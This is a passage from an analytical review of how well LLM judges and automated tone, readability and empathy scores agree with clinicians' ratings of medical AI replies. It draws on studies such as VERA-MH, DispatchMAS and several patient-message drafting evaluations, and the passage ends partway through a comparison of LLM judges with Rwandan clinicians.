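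Bentley's counts allow a fair comparison. Three clinicians form three pairs, so 90 conversations with five ratings each give 1,350 pairs of clinicians' ratings. Of these, 229 (17.0%) disagreed. Pairing the GPT-4o judge with each clinician also gives 1,350 pairs, of which 232 (17.2%) disagreed. The judge's apparent lead disappears in this comparison, but it agreed with the clinicians almost exactly as often as they agreed with each other, which is strong evidence that equal agreement is achievable.

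The evidence on clinical summaries is harder to interpret. Croxford and colleagues compared the judge's median scores with the physicians' median scores, which removes much of the noise, so the ICC of 0.818 does not measure how well one run of the judge agrees with one physician. The ICC probably also pools scores for different qualities, since the reported confidence interval is much narrower than the range of about 0.68 to 0.90 that would normally be expected with only 40 summaries. If the physicians and the judge both tend to give higher scores for comprehensibility than for synthesis, pooling raises the ICC even if they disagree about which summaries are good.

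Replacing one of seven physicians with the judge and checking whether agreement changes is also a weak test. Suppose the physicians' scores correlate at 0.50 with one another, which gives their average a reliability of 0.88. Replacing one physician with a scorer that guesses at random would lower that only to 0.80, and a judge that correlates at 0.30 with each remaining physician would lower it to 0.85. The ICC for single raters would fall further, from 0.50 to 0.36 with the random scorer and to 0.44 with the judge, but a study with 40 test summaries could still miss a drop of 0.06. Finding no significant change therefore does not prove that the judge was as good as the physician it replaced.

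### The alternative annotator test

A better method is to leave out one expert at a time and check whether the judge or that expert agrees more closely with the rest. Both are then compared against the same ratings, which never include the expert's own. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) formalised this method in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their procedure needs at least three human annotators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

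Suppose clinicians A, B and C and a judge each label the same 100 replies. The evaluator first sets A aside and checks, for each reply, whether A's label or the judge's matches more of the labels from B and C. (For numerical scores, the closer score is the better match.) Say A matches better on 14 replies, the judge matches better on 10, and they tie on the other 76. Ties count for both, so A does at least as well as the judge on 90% of replies and the judge does at least as well as A on 86%, a gap of 0.04.

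A t-test then checks whether the gap is reliably smaller than a margin, $\varepsilon$, which the evaluator chooses to allow for the judge's lower cost. The standard error here is about 0.049, so

$$t = \frac{0.04 - \varepsilon}{0.049}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.20$, $t$ is −3.3 and the judge wins against A. With $\varepsilon = 0.10$, $t$ is −1.2, which isn't significant, and the judge loses. The evaluator repeats the comparison with B and then C left out, and applies a stricter threshold for significance because there are several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, here two of the three.

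The result depends heavily on the margin. Across the study's ten datasets, almost all LLMs failed with margins below 0.05 and almost all passed with margins above 0.30. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.20 for experts, reasoning that experts cost more and are more reliable. This gives the judge the most leeway in the fields where a bad rating is likely to do the most damage. With a margin of 0.20 and enough replies, the judge could lose to a clinician on 15 more replies in every 100 than it wins and still pass. A pass therefore means that the judge is not worse by more than the margin. A claim that the judge is as good as an expert needs a much smaller margin, justified before the results are in.

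The test was run on six LLMs from 2024 or earlier. With plain prompts, none passed on news summaries or on comparisons of chatbot conversations, both of which experts had rated. On a set of replies to LGBT teenagers seeking support, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed overall. But when the ten questions on the experts' form were tested separately, all the LLMs passed on whether the reply was sensitive, only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four. The hardest questions often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the teenager's situation.

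Williams and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in health care. Their Mayo Clinic study compared LLM judges with clinicians on answers to community health workers' questions, and the best judge matched human evaluators on only 4 of 11 criteria. A hospital should therefore test a judge on each criterion separately, since the judge may be good enough to replace an expert in checking whether a reply is complete but not in checking whether it fits the patient.

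The test can also mislead when most items get the same rating, as percent agreement can. Experts gave 89% of the news summaries the top score for consistency with the article. A scorer that always gave the top score would tie or win on at least 89% of them and pass. Mistral 7B, a small model, gave similarly lopsided scores for consistency and passed, although its scores across all the qualities correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, which a hospital looking for rare bad replies would need to do.

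An automated judge can beat an expert by repeating the majority's mistake. Suppose clinicians A and B overlook a dangerous drug interaction that C notices. With C left out, a judge that also overlooks the interaction agrees with both remaining clinicians and beats C on that reply. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's label, or the mean for numerical scores. They recognise the problem for subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, where a single sensitive annotator may be the only one to see the offence, and suggest giving such annotators more weight. Weighting does not help in the medical case, where someone would have to check the record to find out who was right.

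### When the experts barely agree

If experts hardly agree with one another, there is little reason to trust an automated judge just because it agrees with them equally well. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had a single-rater ICC of 0.204 for correctness. Suppose experts' ratings correlate at 0.20 because each expert's ratings are a shared standard plus independent noise. Each expert's ratings then correlate at $\sqrt{0.20} \approx 0.45$ with that standard, and so would those of a judge that agreed with the experts as well as they agree with one another.

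Defenders of the argument can reply that it is only comparative. If a hospital already relies on one such expert, the judge is no worse and costs far less. That reply works against someone who wants to keep the expert and reject the judge. But defenders who make it concede that the current ratings are poor, and the sensible response to poor ratings is to improve the rubric or add raters before automating anything.

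Formal tests provide some protection. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, a judge needed more items to pass when noise increased equally in its labels and the annotators' labels. A judge as noisy as the annotators passed on fewer than 50 items with a margin of 0.20, but failed with margins below 0.10. But a judge passed more easily when only the annotators became noisier, so an evaluator can make a judge look good by comparing it with weak annotators. When the annotators were unreliable, adding categories to the scale also made passing easier, because the judge and the excluded annotator both disagreed with the remaining annotators more often, which produced more ties. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report the annotators' agreement and to use a margin of 0.10 or less when that agreement is low.

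Experts can also agree closely without having found the right standard. All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. They trained together on the rubric and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley acknowledges that shared habits at one company may have raised their agreement. The judge may have matched that company's standard for a safe reply, which clinicians elsewhere might not share. Training raters on a common rubric is still good practice, and a hospital that adopts the judge can check the rubric against its own rules.

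### Forcing one label where two are defensible

Agreement figures are calculated as if each reply had one right label. But sometimes a clinician could defend two labels, because the scale is vague or the case lacks context. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and shows that it can lead evaluators to choose the wrong LLM judge.

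Suppose clinicians consider 60 of 100 replies clearly appropriate, 10 clearly inappropriate and 30 defensible either way. When they have to pick one label, they label the 30 borderline replies appropriate. Judge X also rates those 30 as borderline but labels them inappropriate when it has to pick. Judge Y rates them clearly appropriate.

| | Agreement with the clinicians' single labels | Replies it would hold back if "inappropriate" is defensible |
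|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 40 |
| Judge X | 70% | The same 40 |
| Judge Y | 100% | 10 |

A hospital that wants to hold back any reply that might reasonably be called inappropriate should choose X. Y does better on the standard agreement figure, because that figure combines what a rater thinks of a reply with how the rater breaks ties between labels. Single labels aren't enough to separate the two, since infinitely many combinations of underlying opinions could have produced the same labels.

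Guerdan and colleagues tested eight LLM judges on 11 rating tasks. The clearest case was judging whether online comments were toxic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with people's single labels, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers allowed for comments that people might defensibly label either way, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

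The size of that reversal is less certain than its cause. People gave only one label per rating in these datasets, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of assumptions based on how LLMs answered both kinds of question. The experiments show that the distortion can be large, but measuring it in medicine would require asking clinicians for both kinds of rating.

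An evaluator can remedy this by adding a "maybe" option and defining when to use it, or by asking raters to mark every label they would accept. If the single labels already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample helps. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete information. Asking for several labels may take raters more effort, and neither that nor a "maybe" option settles a dispute about what the hospital's rule should be.

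### Equal averages and unequal misses

Even a fair comparison on a clear scale can hide a few serious errors. In the Mayo Clinic study, the physicians found 357 of the assistant's replies incorrect, and the judge passed 35 of them (9.8%). It also rejected 50 of the 928 replies the physicians considered correct. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, which is why the judge's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was close to the physicians'.

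The researchers then reviewed the 50 rejected replies. Half were merely too general for the patient's question, and many of the others sent patients to emergency services without addressing their concern. This suggests that the judge was strict rather than careless. But the researchers did not review the 35 incorrect replies that the judge had passed, which are the ones that could harm patients. The study counts a reply as incorrect for anything from an incomplete answer to a failure to direct a patient to urgent care, so the 35 could be mostly trivial or include several dangerous replies.

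In the VERA-MH results, the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" for 106 ratings, and the four LLM judges each missed between 16 and 24 of them. The GPT-4o judge used this label about as often as the clinicians did overall, but not always in the same cases.

| Dimension | Clinicians' ratings of "high potential for harm" | GPT-4o judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about suicidal thoughts when needed | 145 of 270 (54%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
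| Guides the user to human care | 134 of 270 (50%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |
| Stays within the limits of an AI | 37 of 270 (14%) | 3 of 90 (3%) |
| All five dimensions | 322 of 1,350 (24%) | 98 of 450 (22%) |

Of the clinicians' 37 objections about the limits of an AI, 27 were to chatbots that diagnosed the user with a specific condition. The judge raised that objection once. Some of the clinicians' objections came from a minority of raters, so the judge differs from the consensus less than the table suggests. Still, a developer who relied on this judge could easily conclude that the chatbots rarely diagnose people.

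The best reply to the objection is that clinicians miss serious cases too. In Bentley's study, clinicians disagreed 229 times, and in the most common kind of disagreement (63 cases), one clinician saw best practice where another saw high potential for harm. A judge that misses a fifth of the serious cases may be no worse than a clinician working alone. An evaluator can test this by applying the leave-one-out method to serious cases only and comparing the judge's misses with those of each clinician against the others. Doing this well for each kind of harm takes far more than 106 serious ratings.

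### Replacing one expert and replacing them all

The argument's premise that one expert is enough also depends on who else is rating. Clinicians make different mistakes, so a second clinician can catch some of the first one's, but an LLM judge mostly repeats its mistakes when it is run again. In the VERA-MH study, five runs of the same judge agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98, so another run is a poor substitute for another rater. Two clinicians on a panel of three can still outvote an LLM judge, but if the judge replaces all three raters, its blind spots apply to every reply.

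Using several different LLMs as judges may help. The four VERA-MH judges agreed with one another about as much as the clinicians did (alpha of 0.78 versus 0.77), so they did not simply duplicate one another's ratings. Bentley recommends pooling them. But the alpha doesn't show whether the judges disagree on the dangerous replies or miss the same ones.

The judge can also share blind spots with the system it grades. The Mayo Clinic's assistant and its judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the study lists this as a possible influence on its results. The judge had its own access to clinical guidance, which should have reduced the risk. Evidence that judges favour their own model is mixed. Croxford and colleagues found that GPT-4o graded its own summaries more harshly than another LLM did.

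A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. A judge may replace one expert on a panel, for a stated purpose, if it agrees with the remaining experts about as well as the replaced expert would have on every criterion that matters for that purpose, and misses no more of the serious cases. The experts must also agree with each other well enough for their ratings to be worth matching. The VERA-MH judge meets the condition on overall agreement, but its record on chatbots that diagnose users would keep it from replacing a clinician on that criterion. The Mayo Clinic researchers do not claim that their judge is equivalent to a physician, and they call for studies that fix an acceptable margin in advance. Replacing the whole panel requires a different argument, because the case for using the judge rests on its agreement with experts, and without them no one could check whether that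 agreement continued.

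## Whether communication scores track clinicians' judgements of appropriateness

An automated score for tone, readability, politeness or empathy can stand in for clinicians' judgements of appropriateness only if the two rise and fall together. Developers sometimes report good results on both for the same system and take this as a sign that the two agree, as in *DispatchMAS*, the simulation of emergency calls.

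### One hundred simulated emergency calls

Li and colleagues built the calls from the hospital records of 50 patients. For each patient, the LLM caller played two roles, such as a relative and a bystander, which made 100 calls. At each of the dispatcher's turns, the system sorted the call into one of 32 kinds of emergency, looked up the matching instructions, and wrote a single question or instruction in plain language.

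Four physicians with emergency training rated the transcripts. Each read a share of the calls, and all four rated the same 20 to measure agreement (AC1), which was above 0.70 on every item. According to the physicians, the dispatcher contacted the right additional services, such as police or poison control, in 94% of calls, gave advice in 91%, and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%. They rated the handling of a caller's resistance 4 or 5 out of 5 in 77 of 80 rated cases. Their main reservation was the number of questions, which they rated only "acceptable" (3 out of 5) in 37% of cases.

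Software scored the tone and readability of the dispatcher's messages in the same calls. Sentiment was neutral 73.7% of the time, and emotion was neutral 90.4% of the time. The average Flesch score was 80.9, which corresponds to a 12-year-old's reading level, and a politeness classifier found no impolite messages.

The paper's main text only sets the averages from the automated metrics beside those from the physicians and reports no correlation across calls, although according to the abstract the metrics "corroborated" the physicians' findings. If, for example, 60 of the 100 calls were polite and six failed to reach the right services, the averages would be the same whether all six failures were polite calls or none were. The study can't measure system-level agreement either, because it tested only one dispatcher and had no others to rank it against.

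Li and colleagues are more cautious in the methods section than in the abstract. Because the classifiers were not trained on emergency calls, they treat the labels as approximate indicators of style and say they did not intend them to support clinical conclusions about single cases. The labels do support the modest claim that the dispatcher sounded calmer than the callers, 46% of whose messages were labelled negative.

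The physicians also agreed less well about failures than an AC1 above 0.70 suggests. They differed significantly on whether the dispatcher had contacted the right services (chi-squared = 16.0). One physician answering "no" for five of the 20 shared calls, and the other three never doing so, would give exactly this value. The share of "yes" answers would then be 94%, as published, and AC1 would be 0.86, but Fleiss's kappa would be −0.07. If this reconstruction is right, none of the other physicians judged those five calls to be failures, and a tone score can hardly predict failures that the experts don't agree on.

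### Faults that polite, readable messages can contain

Li and colleagues reviewed examples of failed calls and found patterns that included question overload and premature misclassification. Politeness and readability scores would probably not have detected either problem.

"Is he breathing?" has a Flesch score of 91.0, and "Is he awake? Is he breathing? Is he bleeding? What is your address?" has a score of 92.9. The formula uses averages, so the number of questions does not itself affect the score. Adding "please" to each question might raise the politeness score but would slightly worsen the overload. A count of questions would be a better metric for this problem, and the physicians' middling ratings for the number of questions suggest that they had noticed it.

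In a premature misclassification, the dispatcher settles on the wrong kind of emergency too early. Suppose a caller reports that his father has collapsed and is jerking, and the dispatcher assumes a seizure without asking whether the father is breathing normally. Cardiac arrest can start with similar movements. "Move the chairs away from him and don't hold him down" is calm, short and polite, and it is sound advice for a seizure, but it delays the chest compressions that a man in cardiac arrest needs. To find the mistake, a scorer must compare the instruction with the caller's description and know what else could explain the symptoms.

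Readability scores would catch medical jargon, one of the problems Li and colleagues tested in a supplementary experiment that kept the cases the same and changed only how the dispatcher phrased questions. "Is he short of breath?" has a Flesch score of 117.2, while "Is he experiencing dyspnoea?" has a score of −8.7. In another version, the dispatcher asked several questions at once, which lowered the ratings for how well the dispatcher worked with the caller. Asking one question at a time earned the most consistently favourable ratings.

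This experiment is close to the test missing from the main comparison, because it varied the phrasing of the same medical problem. Scoring each version for tone and readability would have shown whether those scores changed with the ratings. The main text reports how the phrasing affected the ratings, but not how it affected the automated communication scores.

### Matching a trait and predicting appropriateness

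Researchers can validate a communication score against human ratings of the same trait, for instance by checking whether people find replies with high automated empathy scores more empathetic. They can also check whether the score predicts clinicians' judgements of appropriateness. Agreement with human ratings of the trait does little to guarantee that a score will predict clinicians' judgements, although it is often treated as progress towards that.

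Let $r_{ST}$ be the correlation between the score and human ratings of the trait, and $r_{TA}$ the correlation between those ratings and appropriateness. The correlation between the score and appropriateness can then lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{ST}\,r_{TA} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{ST}^2)(1 - r_{TA}^2)}$$

With an excellent empathy score ($r_{ST} = 0.76$) and a fairly strong link between empathy and appropriateness ($r_{TA} = 0.50$), the correlation between the score and appropriateness can be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.94. If the score is related to appropriateness only through empathy, this correlation is 0.76 × 0.50 = 0.38, and the score accounts for about 14% of the variation in appropriateness.

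The correlation could be lower, or even negative, if the score also increases with something more common in bad replies. For example, a classifier might give higher scores to replies with reassuring phrases, and an LLM might use more of them when it can't answer the patient's question.

### Agreement with human ratings of the same trait

LLM judges can match human ratings of communication well. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge for SOPHIE, a platform where clinicians practise difficult conversations with a simulated patient. The judge read transcripts and graded the clinician on empowering the patient, being explicit and empathising.

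The human ratings came from standardised patients, people trained to play patients in medical teaching. Thirteen had taken part in the conversations, and the researchers treated them as one rater. Four others had watched the recordings. The judge's overall scores had a correlation of 0.759 with the average of the five human raters and an ICC of 0.746 (95% confidence interval 0.640 to 0.830).

Hasan's team also compared each human source with the average of the other four. Those correlations ranged from 0.625 to 0.825, which placed the judge third of six. This is close to the leave-one-out comparison a fair test needs, but the judge's reference average included one extra rater, which gave the judge an advantage of about 0.01.

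The overall figure does not show that the judge was weak at scoring one skill. Its correlation with the human average was 0.799 for empowering and 0.670 for empathising, but only 0.426 for being explicit. None of the ten LLM set-ups the team tried got above 0.598 on being explicit, and the reason is unknown, according to the paper.

Several features of the study probably make the agreement look better than a hospital could expect. The researchers rescaled each human rater's scores using that rater's own lowest and highest scores, which removed much of the difference in leniency before they calculated the ICC. They chose the judge from the ten set-ups using the same data on which they reported its agreement. All the conversations came from one scenario, in which an older woman with advanced cancer considers her treatment options, but the platform now uses the judge in 24 scenarios, including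 dentistry and neonatal care.

The result is still good evidence that an LLM can grade communication skills about as well as one trained person. It does not extend to appropriateness, because the raters were not clinicians, they graded people's speech rather than an LLM's written replies, and none of the three skills is medical correctness.

Word-based scores have a much weaker link to human ratings. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians at NYU Langone Health reviewed replies to patients' messages, about half drafted by GPT-4 and the rest written by staff. The researchers scored the wording with TextBlob, a program that rates a text's positivity from −1 to 1 and its subjectivity from 0 to 1.

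The 41 replies that physicians marked as empathetic averaged 0.26 for positivity, compared with 0.15 for the other 166. For subjectivity, the averages were 0.56 and 0.40. Both differences are statistically significant, but the groups overlap heavily. Judging by the published averages and spreads, a randomly chosen empathetic reply would be more positive than a randomly chosen other reply about 66% of the time, and more subjective about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

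Even the link between positive tone and empathy ratings may not be mainly about empathy. Physicians could mark a reply as empathetic only after they had called it usable, so the replies not marked empathetic include all the unusable ones. Physicians chose "empathetic" 45 times, 32 of them for GPT-4's drafts, which were also generally more positive than staff replies. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how GPT-4 writes. Separating empathy from GPT-4's style would require checking whether, among GPT-4's drafts alone, the more positive ones were also more empathetic.

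### Tone, readability and the quality of a draft

The same physicians also judged how well each reply communicated and whether they would rather use it than start from a blank page. The table compares these ratings with the automated scores for GPT-4's drafts and the staff replies.

| | GPT-4's drafts | Staff replies |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity (TextBlob) | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| School grade needed to read the text | 8.1 | 6.5 |
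| Physicians' rating for communication (out of 5) | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Share the physicians would use | 69% | 65% |

The staff replies scored better on readability, but the physicians thought GPT-4's drafts communicated better. GPT-4's drafts also scored higher on positivity, which matched the physicians' communication ratings. Neither score would have helped much with the decision to use a draft, because the proportions of GPT-4 and staff replies that physicians would use did not differ significantly (69% and 65%).

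Physicians may be poor judges of what patients can read. If so, readability scores would be a useful check because they differ from the physicians' ratings, but they could not replace those ratings.

Small and colleagues also found that the physicians barely agreed with one another, with an ICC of 0.094 for communication style and 0.012 for usability. Even an automated score that captured everything the physicians' ratings had in common would have an expected correlation with one physician's ratings of only about 0.31 for style and 0.11 for usability, the square roots of the ICCs. These upper limits are rough because only 86 replies had more than one reader. A low correlation in such data could therefore mean that the metric is poor, that the ratings are mostly noise, or both.

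Results for newer models are similar. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, compared three systems on 51 messages from cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. One was the drafting tool sold by Epic, a maker of electronic health record software. The hospital had built the other two, which retrieved information from the patient's records and wrote a reply with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians with access to the records rated all the drafts without knowing which system had written them.

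TextBlob's positivity scores separated the systems differently from the clinicians' quality ratings. The clinicians gave Epic's drafts an average of 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality, GPT-4.1's 4.27 and Gemini's 4.39, with no significant difference between GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Gemini's drafts nevertheless scored significantly higher for positivity than those of both GPT-4.1 and Epic. The paper reports no significant difference in positivity between Epic and GPT-4.1, although the clinicians rated GPT-4.1's drafts much higher.

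Cao and colleagues point out that more positive sentiment does not necessarily make a reply more appropriate. The clinicians' comments help to explain why. Some noted that Epic's drafts offered acknowledgement, reassurance and supportive language instead of answering the patient's question. Those drafts would score well on a measure that counts supportive wording, but in the clinicians' ratings Epic's drafts trailed furthest on empathy and completeness. Perhaps the clinicians saw little empathy in a kind reply that left the patient without an answer, or perhaps their low opinion of the content lowered all their ratings.

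In the better systems, a good tone also concealed errors that would not affect a tone score. For one man with prostate cancer, all three systems recommended a blood test every six months, which was wrong for his situation. One of Gemini's drafts wrongly told a patient to fast before the same kind of test.

The study also used an entailment classifier, with each patient's message as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. The classifier gave clinicians' replies an average contradiction probability of 0.198, compared with 0.013 to 0.025 for the three systems. Counting contradiction as a fault would therefore rank the clinicians' replies last, but their higher score may reflect cases where clinicians corrected a patient's assumption or answered "no".

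The clinicians agreed more about empathy (an average weighted kappa of 0.61) than about correctness (0.25), partly because the systems differed more in empathy. Larger differences make agreement easier, as they did for the radiologists who rated conciseness. The higher agreement also makes it easier to get a good result when validating an automated score for empathy than for correctness.

The comparison has the same gap as *DispatchMAS*. Cao's team had tone scores and clinicians' ratings for the same 153 drafts, but the paper compares the systems' averages and doesn't report whether clinicians rated the more positive drafts higher. Three systems are far too few to establish that the two measures agree at the system level.

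### Empathetic drafts that ask no questions

An empathy score also loses its value when nearly every reply is empathetic. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues compared LLM drafts with clinicians' replies to the same patients in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026). They worked with clinicians to identify eight themes in good replies, including empathy, questions about symptoms and plans for what to do if things get worse. They then trained a classifier to find these themes in each sentence, which achieved an F1 score of 0.82 against experts' labels.

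The table gives the share of replies that contained each theme. The LLMs were three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. "Unadapted" models had only a short prompt, "fine-tuned" models were trained on 144,000 real exchanges, and "theme-trained" models were trained to favour replies that covered the themes.

| Theme | Clinicians | Unadapted | Fine-tuned | Theme-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
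| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| Plan in case things get worse | 22% | 18% | 2% | 25% |

The fine-tuned models scored 97% on empathy and the theme-trained models scored 99%. But 29% of the theme-trained models' drafts contained questions about symptoms, compared with 2% of the fine-tuned models' drafts. A developer who compared only the empathy scores would have missed this difference.

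Checking single drafts for empathy would also miss most of the drafts that fail to ask about symptoms when the clinician did. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and the unadapted models in 2% of theirs, so in at least 34% of cases the clinician asked and the model did not. Rejecting every draft without empathy would remove only 6% of the drafts. Even if all the rejected drafts were missing questions, the check would catch fewer than one in five of the drafts with that problem.

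A draft can leave out a question that one clinician asked and still be appropriate, since another clinician might not have asked it either. Seegmiller and colleagues measured how much clinicians' replies differ by having three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treating one clinician's reply as a draft for another. A fine-tuned LLM judge matched the content sentence by sentence, and the F1 score was only 0.24. The best LLM drafts, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that explained the themes, scored 0.26.

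By that measure, Gemini's drafts were as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's would have been. The drafts contained more of what the clinician wanted to write (43%, compared with 25% for a colleague's reply), but the clinician would have kept only 20% of the draft. Agreement was especially low on plans for what to do if the patient got worse, partly because some clinicians thought such plans burdened patients more than they helped.

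Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, put the finding more bluntly in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026): "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." The data support the first half of her statement and, for questions to patients, much of the second. The article's suggestion that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply has less support, because the researchers did not time anyone and estimated that the best drafts would reduce editing by 25% to 26%, if adding and deleting text take equal effort.

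### What a clinician's use of a draft measures

Some studies look at clinicians' use of LLM drafts rather than at expert ratings. *Application of unified health large language model evaluation framework* (Hong, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians' decisions to use replies drafted by Epic's tool correlated strongly with quantitative metrics. At first sight, this is the best evidence that automated scores predict what clinicians want.

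However, the metrics covered content as well as manner, and the abstract gives neither a coefficient nor a separate result for manner. The other findings suggest that manner was not the deciding factor. The drafts were fluent, clear and almost free of toxic language, but had problems with coherence and completeness. If nearly all the drafts were fluent, fluency can't explain why clinicians used some and ignored others. Hong and colleagues conclude that automated metrics are not ready to fully replace human evaluation, but can help monitor a system and check updated versions.

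Using a draft is also a different decision from judging it appropriate. A clinician may ignore a sound draft because a phone call would be better or a standard reply would be quicker. Another may open a poor draft, keep the greeting and rewrite the rest. In the NYU Langone survey, physicians gave reasons for calling 86 of GPT-4's drafts usable. They said that editing would be quicker than starting afresh for 62 drafts and that the content was actionable or educational for 58, but cited empathy for only 32.

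Clinicians use few AI-drafted replies in practice. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians used available drafts about 20% of the time in a study of more than 55,000 patient messages. *Poetic or Prosaic?*, a preprint, reports that 30 primary care physicians used 11% of the 21,073 drafts they saw. With use this low, most unused drafts were probably not dangerous or rude, and a metric that predicts use may mostly predict which messages are easy to answer.

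*Poetic or Prosaic?* also reports that BERTScore correlated strongly with physicians' opinions of a message's effectiveness and safety when a draft had been used. BERTScore here appears to measure how close the draft was to the message the physician finally sent. It therefore measures editing rather than tone, and it cannot be calculated until the physician has finished the message. A high score could mean that the draft was good or that the physician barely changed it. The messages that physicians sent were more readable than the drafts, which favours a communication score, but the abstract does not report whether physicians rated more readable messages as safer or more effective.

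### The evidence side by side

The first two rows of the table compare a score with human ratings of the same trait or a closely related one, and the other rows compare a score with some form of clinical judgement. The study by Small and colleagues appears twice, and its second entry concerns readability.

| Trait and metric | Human criterion | Level of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three communication skills, LLM judge (Hasan and colleagues) | Standardised patients' ratings of the same skills | Single conversations | Correlation 0.759 overall, 0.426 to 0.799 by skill |
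| Positive wording, TextBlob (Small and colleagues) | Physicians' label "empathetic" | Groups of replies | 0.26 for empathetic replies, 0.15 for others |
| Readability, Flesch-Kincaid grade (Small and colleagues) | Physicians' communication ratings | Averages of two sources | Opposite order |
| Tone, politeness and readability, classifiers and Flesch (Li and colleagues) | Physicians' ratings of advice and dispatch | Averages of one system | Both favourable, no correlation reported |
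| Positive wording, TextBlob (Cao and colleagues) | Clinicians' ratings of overall quality | Averages of three systems | Different groupings |
| Presence of empathy, theme classifier (Seegmiller and colleagues) | Themes in clinicians' own replies | Averages of several model types | Empathy nearly constant while questions varied from 2% to 29% |
| Mixed quality metrics (Hong and colleagues) | Decision to use a draft | Drafts | "Strong" correlation, not separated by manner |
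| Similarity to the sent message, BERTScore (*Poetic or Prosaic?*) | Physicians' views of effectiveness and safety | Messages | "Strong" correlation, but not a communication score |

The evidence on appropriateness is thin. None of these comparisons reports a reply-by-reply correlation between a score for manner alone and clinicians' judgements of appropriateness. The mismatches in the table are only weak evidence against a relationship, because a score can fail to separate three systems and still be related to quality within each of them.

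To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, a study needs about 194 independently rated replies. If the clinicians' ratings have a reliability of only 0.5, the expected observed correlation falls to 0.14 and the study needs about 390 replies. Averaging several clinicians' ratings of each reply would reduce that number. Li's, Small's and Cao's teams already have automated scores and clinicians' ratings for the same texts, so they could calculate the missing correlations, although each would be imprecise. They would have to calculate them within each system, because otherwise a difference between two systems' writing styles could be mistaken for a link between tone and quality.

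## Failures that automated scores miss and failures that experts miss

A metric that tracks clinicians' ratings poorly is a bad substitute for them, but it can still be a useful second check if it catches bad replies that clinicians overlook. Two evaluators have complementary failures when they make errors on different cases.

An automated judge that agrees closely with an expert can be a poor complement to that expert, because it may miss the same failures. Suppose a clinician reads 100 harmful replies and misses 20 of them. Judge P misses 15, all of which the clinician also missed. Judge Q misses 40, all of which the clinician caught. P is the better judge on its own and agrees with the clinician on 95 of the 100 replies, while Q agrees on only 40. Selecting a judge by agreement alone would favor P, even though the clinician and P together miss 15 harmful replies and the clinician and Q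 together miss none.

If two evaluators miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the harmful replies, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Two evaluators who each miss 20% of faulty replies will together miss 4% if their errors are unrelated, 12% if the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is 0.5, and 20% if they always miss the same replies. But a hospital that acts on either evaluator's objection also gets the false alarms of both.

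### Five judges and six Rwandan clinicians

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* provides the most detailed comparison of what LLM judges and clinicians notice. Rwandan community health workers wrote questions of the kind they would ask a clinician, and five LLMs and a group of local clinicians answered them. Six other clinicians, from Butaro District Hospital, rated the answers to 524 questions on 11 criteria. Two of the six independently scored each answer from 1 to 5, then discussed any scores more than a point apart, so the study's standard is a negotiated local consensus.

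Five LLM judges received the same rubric and four worked examples. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column of the table shows how much the odds of a higher rating rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer.

| Evaluator | Criteria matched (of 11) | Overall tendency | Odds ratio for length |
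|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | – | 1.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Close to the clinicians | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Lenient | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsh | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Very lenient | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Lenient | 1.98 |

Pooling the judges helped only a little. A jury that gave all five judges equal weight matched the clinicians on one criterion. The best jury, weighted mostly towards Claude and Gemini, matched them on five criteria. The researchers had chosen its weights to fit the clinicians' scores, so even the one extra criterion might not carry over to new answers.

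These matches concern average scores. On single answers, weighted kappa between a judge and a clinician averaged 0.22, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians.

The clearest failure was on demographic bias, where the rubric covered how well an answer avoided bias based on traits such as age, gender or income. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, but the clinicians saw bias in some answers, and pooling the judges' scores did not help.

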